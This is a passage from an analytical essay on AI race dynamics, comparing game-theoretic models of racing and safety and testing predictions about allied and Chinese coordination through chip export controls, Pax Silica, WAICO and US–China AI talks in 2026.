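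Secrecy helps in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams choose their precautions once and can use information about each other only to judge how close the race is. It hurts in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms keep adjusting and can also use the information to check that their rival is holding back.

### A decisive prize or shared gains

Armstrong and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues, and Roussel and colleagues each use a single number to describe how much worse losing the race is than winning it. When that number is high, the prize is decisive.

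The case for a decisive prize rests mainly on military power. Stafford and colleagues argue that AI can scale up quickly, so a breakthrough could shift the balance of power before a rival can respond. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that if the United States alone stopped developing superintelligence, China would gain an enormous advantage.

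On the other view, most of the benefits spread. A new medicine helps patients in both blocs, and rivals learn from each other's discoveries. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits but that equal progress by both raises them. Roussel and colleagues allow the loser to benefit from spillovers. They say that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises important challenges to the idea of a decisive advantage.

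Which side is right determines whether a bloc's interests conflict with everyone's. If the rival bloc gains 1 unit from each contribution instead of losing 0.4, all eight members together gain as long as *d* is below 0.25, the same range in which the contributing bloc gains. Any contribution that benefits one bloc then benefits both. If the rival loses anything, some level of risk is acceptable to each bloc but bad for the two combined.

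None of these models measures how decisive the prize is, and the answer probably differs between parts of AI, since a cyberweapon is worth more if the other side lacks it and a cancer drug isn't. For the most advanced systems, the hasty race seems the closest match if the shared risk is substantial and the side that falls behind loses a lot. If the shared risk is small, the competition would more likely resemble a fight for advantage when falling behind means losing a lot, and productive investment when it doesn't.

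### When each side has many members

Most of these models treat each side as one player. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, acknowledges that the real race may also involve private companies and smaller states. Treating a side as one player matters because members of a bloc can fail their side in two opposite ways.

Firms may contribute too little, as in most of the public-goods experiments. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may delay deploying AI to learn from rivals' experiments without taking the risk themselves.

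Firms may also race more than is good for their own bloc. Suppose *d* is 0.3, so that each contribution leaves the bloc 0.2 units worse off. If a firm also takes 0.9 units of business from other firms in its bloc by moving faster, it gains a net 0.1 units by contributing. Every firm then races, although the bloc would be better off if they all stopped. Cooperation within the bloc would mean agreeing to slow down, which would also help the rival.

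Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a detailed version of this argument for companies within one country. Three companies start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the probability is 6%. If only one company adopts that slow pace, the others slow down only partly and the probability is still 57%.

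The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not a measurement. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed.

Gan's model of companies leaves out foreign rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that a rule that slows one country's companies can make the world less safe if a rival country keeps racing. In its example, the follower is six months behind and learns so much from the leader that it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Some domestic safety rules reduce the leader's own risk but raise global risk, because they slow the leader at a late stage and let the follower catch up when the systems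 are most dangerous.

Both countries gain if they pause together, but each is tempted to advance in secret. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could catch up faster, and the other would have less time to respond. In the example, monitoring can sustain the agreement for about 19 months, or 32 months if it costs half as much. The calculation assumes each country can control its companies. A country that cannot might break an agreement its government wants to keep.

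### Four predictions

The experiments suggest four predictions about the blocs, but direct behavioural evidence for them is scarce. In the game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people responded to their opponent's earlier choices and chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. This supports the idea that haste depends on the rival but does not show how teammates treat each other.

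As rivalry grows, members should contribute more to their own bloc. Rising investment would be weak evidence of this, because firms also invest when they expect higher profits. A better measure is what members give up without compensation, such as sales to the other bloc or research they could have kept to themselves. These sacrifices should increase more after the rival advances than when the market grows equally fast without such an advance. The prediction fails if members contribute only where it is profitable, because incentives would then explain their behaviour.

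Members who hold back should also face more pressure from their own side, as low spenders did in Nottingham. Researchers could count the threats, lost contracts and public accusations that firms or allies face when they keep trading with the rival or refuse to share costs. The pressure should fall on those who contribute least to the competition, whatever their reasons. A company that slows down for safety would look like a free rider to the rest of its bloc, even if it is protecting everyone.

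Cooperation across the blocs should decline as rivalry increases. The Prague experiment with former opponents gives this borderline support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, which would make joint safety work harder. The models of restraint suggest the opposite if rivals come to see the shared risk as greater, so a test has to track both rivalry and perceived risk. The prediction is wrong if joint research and exchanges about accidents increase with rivalry while perceived risk stays the same.

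Finally, people should mobilise more for a policy presented as defence than for the same policy presented as a way to get ahead. Researchers could test this by randomly varying how they describe an expensive AI programme while keeping its price and effects the same. The Jena results suggest, more specifically, that a threat to the country as a whole should raise contributions, while a threat to each person individually should not. Participants would need to give up real money or time, because they could agree with a policy in a survey without giving up anything.

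## Allied coordination under United States–China AI rivalry

If rivalry strengthens cooperation inside a bloc, its members should give up more for one another as the rival advances, not just sign more agreements. By early December 2026, some American allies and companies had given up business with China, but usually under pressure from Washington. Most of the broader agreements on both sides required little of their members or offered them something in return.

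### Chipmaking machines

The clearest sacrifice American allies make is giving up sales of chipmaking machines to China. Advanced AI chips require lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind. When ASML gives up a sale to China, it loses the revenue, while every country that wants to slow China's progress benefits. Export controls are therefore a public good for the United States and its allies, and each country would rather have the others bear the cost.

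The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019. In 2023 it extended the ban to the best of the previous generation, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Japan restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that year.

IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) links the 2023 Dutch rules to American pressure. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan opinion piece, describes an earlier case from Trump's first term, in which Secretary of State Mike Pompeo objected to the planned sale of a machine to China and Dutch officials saw an American intelligence assessment. The export licence then lapsed, and the machine was never shipped. If this account is right, Washington may have persuaded the Dutch as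 well as pressured them, and the outcome alone cannot show which mattered more.

The controls also left a lot of trade unrestricted. Chinese firms' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, even as the Dutch government tightened its controls, because they were buying large numbers of DUV machines that the rules still allowed. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese chip factories now have at least 340 of these machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023.

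A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would close most of this gap by giving allies 150 days (in the Senate's version) or 240 days (in the House's) to adopt restrictions comparable to America's. If an ally did not comply, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's equipment. The bill also covers servicing of machines that ASML has already sold. IO+ reports that ASML's finance chief expects a full ban on servicing to cut revenue by 14–15%, which would be roughly €4.6–4.9 billion on the company's 2025 sales.

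Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November, "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it." The Dutch government doesn't oppose export controls as such, but it prefers voluntary cooperation between countries and a separate decision on each licence.

This pressure fits the second prediction because it falls on a member that contributes less than the strongest member wants. But the MATCH Act would go further than the fines that players in Nottingham imposed on each other, since Washington could make the contribution on the other country's behalf. American toolmakers may also have a commercial reason to support the act, because they already face strict limits on sales to China and lose business if foreign competitors do not.

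Europe is also reluctant because it and the United States do not see the same country as their main opponent. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), argues that Europe's primary security problem is Russia and that Washington seems accommodating towards it. In the experiments, by contrast, all members of a group faced the same rival.

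The other source is a sense of unfairness. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, complains that Washington wants to block European machine sales to China while letting American firms sell AI chips there. Conditional cooperators in a public goods game react the same way when they see a teammate holding back contributions.

### Nvidia and Congress

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, has a strong commercial interest in selling to China. In 2025 it led a lobbying campaign against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on its chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the White House backed the campaign and Congress dropped the measure from the annual defence bill. On the American side too, an important member of the bloc resisted giving up sales, with help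 from its own government.

A year later, the pressure had turned against Nvidia. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed that the next defence bill would include the MATCH Act and two bills restricting chip sales. Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the company's compliance with export controls. Nvidia said it had stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip the government licenses for China. Nvidia may have given up less than it appears, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Chinese customers were ordering few H200s.

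The bills have support in both parties. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, backs all three, and a House committee approved its version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8. The Chinese threat may have united American politicians, but this support alone does not show that it has.

In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), Rachel Myrick tested the claim that foreign threats reduce division at home. She analysed congressional speeches, opinion polls and a survey experiment that drew attention to a security threat from China. Threats explained little of the division over foreign policy or the hostility between supporters of the two parties. How people responded to a threat depended on the political climate at home.

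The history of the chip bills fits Myrick's conclusion. Hindustan Times reports that the bills had stalled for more than a year despite the continuing rivalry with China. They advanced after a scandal over Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. The scandal could have this effect only because many legislators already saw China as a threat, so rivalry may have been necessary but not sufficient. But Myrick studied parties and voters, so her results are weak evidence on whether a threat makes companies or allied governments cooperate.

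American AI companies have also made joint commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls and an outside auditor for each company. The accord is at least formally voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Signing it doesn't show that the companies gave anything up. It is also poor evidence of cooperation against China, because the companies would have reasons to reassure customers and regulators about oversight even without a foreign rival.

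### Supply chains and safety institutes

Most of America's allies have not had to give up a large market for AI policy. Many have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and software for AI. By mid-2026, 24 countries, including the United States, had signed its declaration. The declaration does not appear to bind them as a treaty would, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

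Ten participants, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom but not the Netherlands, signed a second declaration in San Francisco on 15 November. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories call protecting sensitive technologies essential to their security and resolve to set up working groups. They also promise to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", which leaves each country to decide its own policy.

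Members expect to gain from taking part. The Philippine government has proposed a technology corridor with sites for chip design, data centres and mineral processing, and Philstar's *Pax Silica* (2026) reports that local companies are looking for a role in it. Israeli officials hope to depend less on outside suppliers and to lead in protecting computing infrastructure, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. Both countries may also be truly concerned about China, but if a country would join for the investment alone, its membership is not evidence that rivalry has made it more loyal.

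Pax Silica would be better evidence if its working groups asked members to do something expensive, such as buying minerals from a partner for more than China charges. Members that agreed without a subsidy would be contributing to the group. So far, the declaration resembles the promise to begin by cooperating in the Nice experiment more than a record of repeated contributions.

Allied cooperation on AI safety has changed direction. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to develop shared methods for testing advanced models. The British government renamed its own body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June, the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to assess adversaries' AI systems and guard against foreign regulation that the department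 considered burdensome for American firms. The international network later replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science".

Testing methods that anyone can use are a global public good, whereas an assessment of a rival's models mainly serves one's own side. The American centre's new tasks therefore shift some of its effort from a global good to a local one, which is what we would expect if rivalry were growing. The change of government in Washington explains the timing at least as well. President Trump took office in January 2025 more hostile to AI regulation than his predecessor, and his administration might have made the same change without a challenge from China. The network also survived, so its members kept working together on evaluation.

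### Disputes among the allies

The United States has used tariffs against the same countries whose help it wants in its rivalry with China. In July 2025, it agreed to charge 15% on most imports from Japan and the European Union, and Japan promised $550 billion of investment in the United States. In a joint statement with the United States the following month, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to keep technology from reaching "destinations of concern".

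The EU had three motives for its plan to buy chips, which on paper is a substantial contribution to the American bloc. It was under pressure in a negotiation over tariffs, it received a limit on tariffs in return, and European governments wanted the chips for their own computing centres.

The allies also disagree on how to regulate AI. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers, including American ones, and American officials have repeatedly criticised European rules. The allies split at a summit in Paris in February 2025, where France, like China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined.

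Allied coordination on China has been intermittent. Shorouk News reports in *عقد الاجتماع الثامن للحوار الأمريكي الأوروبي حول الصين في بروكسل* that American and European officials met in Brussels in early December 2026 for the eighth round of their dialogue on China. The previous round was in September 2024. Anyone who argues that rivalry steadily brings allies together has to explain why the meetings stopped during those two years, even as competition over AI intensified.

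### China's partners and companies

China presents its coalition as open to everyone. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for international cooperation on computing infrastructure, standards and safety, and proposed an international organisation for AI. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries.

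President Xi Jinping called the organisation an answer to the Global South. He also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). There is no sign that China pressed the founders to join or that membership requires them to stop dealing with American companies. Countries without advanced AI industries have good reason to want training and a say in the rules, whatever they think of the United States.

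Membership can be a weak measure of loyalty. Indonesia is a founder of WAICO and has not signed the Pax Silica declaration, but Mondaq notes that it appears to have separate arrangements with American organisations. A country can benefit from both sides as long as neither makes it choose.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes WAICO as a way to make AI an international public good. WAICO will provide a global good if it publishes safety research that any country can use, but only a local good for a Chinese bloc if it mainly gives members access to Chinese chips and models.

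The controls have forced Chinese companies to coordinate more closely. In July 2025, several Chinese model developers and chipmakers, including Huawei, formed an alliance to make their products work together. Hindustan Times cites estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chipmaking-tool sales has risen from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, is using DUV machines to make AI processors for Huawei. Industry insiders think only about 40% of these chips work, compared with the usual 80%.

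Somebody on the Chinese side pays for that waste, but the payment is not necessarily a voluntary contribution. A company that cannot buy the best foreign chips will buy domestic ones even if it cares only about profit. The H200 is a better test of voluntary contribution because Chinese firms could buy it under licence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent attributes the small number of orders to China's effort to build its own chip industry.

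Even then, companies may not have chosen freely. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology firms to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. If officials also discouraged purchases of the H200, the low orders show the state's power over companies rather than their willingness to sacrifice.

The Chinese evidence also shows how each bloc's controls can strengthen the other bloc. American restrictions give Chinese firms a reason to work with domestic suppliers, and those suppliers' progress gives American politicians a reason to demand tighter restrictions. ASML's finance chief similarly warns that cutting off sales would make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the growth of China's toolmakers gives the warning some support.

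### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The third prediction is that cooperation between the blocs declines as rivalry grows. Instead, the United States and China began a new dialogue on AI while continuing to compete.

Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. The talks left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called an exchange during that round of trade negotiations the two countries' first AI dialogue. During Xi's state visit later that week, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they planned the next round for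 November.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

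UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported on 21 November that the next US–China AI dialogue would take place on the 27th, but as of 4 December there was no clear public evidence that it had. When the two countries held farm trade talks on 23 and 24 November, China's commerce ministry announced them the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The lack of an announcement about the AI meeting therefore suggests a delay, though the governments may have met without publicising it.

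Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said the technology should stay under human control but named no military limits, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

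So far, the United States and China have cooperated mainly on matters that do not require either to slow down. An incident channel could reduce the danger of an accident or a false alarm without changing who leads. Bessent drew the same distinction after the meeting in Shenzhen, saying that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition and that the United States "must stay ahead". Trump put the stakes more starkly, saying "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). SI, or "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI. In the race models, seeing the prize as decisive in this way makes a pause harder to sustain.

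On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, had just accused Washington of promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports.

These events count against a simple version of the third prediction, because rivalry and official contact increased together. They do not refute the version that allows for shared risk, since concern about accidents appears to have grown over the same period. Leaders of AI companies expressed this concern publicly. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments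 to cooperate internationally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the pace needed managing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

Both companies can admit evaluators without waiting for China, but to slow down, each would need some assurance that its competitors at home and abroad were slowing down too. Other companies were less convinced. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. In November his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned about losing control of superintelligence and called for developers to leave the "default path", but he did not set out a plan for a joint slowdown. Trump said he opposed any rules that would "stifle" the technology.

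### Other explanations for the cooperation

No one can observe how the United States and its allies would have developed AI without a Chinese competitor. Between 2019 and 2026, AI also became far more valuable, Russia invaded Ukraine, and the United States changed presidents twice. So even if allied cooperation had risen exactly in step with China's progress, this would not prove that rivalry caused it.

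At least three other explanations could account for much of the record. Allies may cooperate because the United States can punish them if they don't, because cooperation is profitable, or because they fear AI accidents. The table lists observations that would help distinguish these explanations from an effect of rivalry itself.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
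| Rivalry with China | Allies give up business after a Chinese advance, without threats or compensation | They do no more after such advances than after other growth in the AI market |
| American leverage | Allies tighten controls after threats, and those most dependent on American parts and buyers give up most | They keep or tighten their controls after the threat has gone |
| Trade interest | Countries join where they expect investment, deal with both sides and lose interest if the money does not come | They keep expensive commitments that bring them no business |
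| Fear of accidents | Cooperation follows serious incidents and includes the rival | It follows the rival's advances and excludes the rival from safety work |

Leverage fits the Dutch case better than the other explanations do, since the Netherlands resists new controls and objects mainly to losing its right to decide. Trade interest fits the Philippines and probably many of WAICO's founders. Fear of accidents is the most natural explanation for the incident channel, although both governments also had wider diplomatic reasons to show they could work together.

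However, leverage and rivalry can jointly explain allied cooperation. If Washington presses the Dutch because it fears China, rivalry has increased cooperation through pressure, much as players in Nottingham made their teammates spend more. In that case, the allies themselves would not have become more willing to make sacrifices. One could test this by checking whether American threats become more frequent after Chinese advances and are rarer in fields where China is not a serious competitor. The tariffs on Japan and Europe suggest that Washington also uses its power over allies for purposes unrelated to AI.

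The fourth prediction, that people mobilise more for defence than to get ahead, is the hardest to check against this record. Bessent calls American leadership in AI the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the San Francisco declaration refers to protecting critical systems from those who would harm them. Xi objects to countries placing their own security above that of others. Because governments on both sides describe their policies as protective, there are few policies presented as attempts to get ahead to compare them with. In Myrick's survey experiment, drawing attention to a threat from China did little to unite Americans, which is a reason for caution about the prediction.

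Congress's decision on the MATCH Act could soon provide some evidence of whether the Dutch are cooperating willingly. If the bill becomes law and the Netherlands then restricts ASML further, it will be impossible to tell whether the Dutch acted out of concern about China or because Washington would otherwise have acted in their place. If Congress drops the bill and the Dutch government still tightens its rules, at ASML's expense and without compensation, that would be much stronger evidence of willing cooperation.
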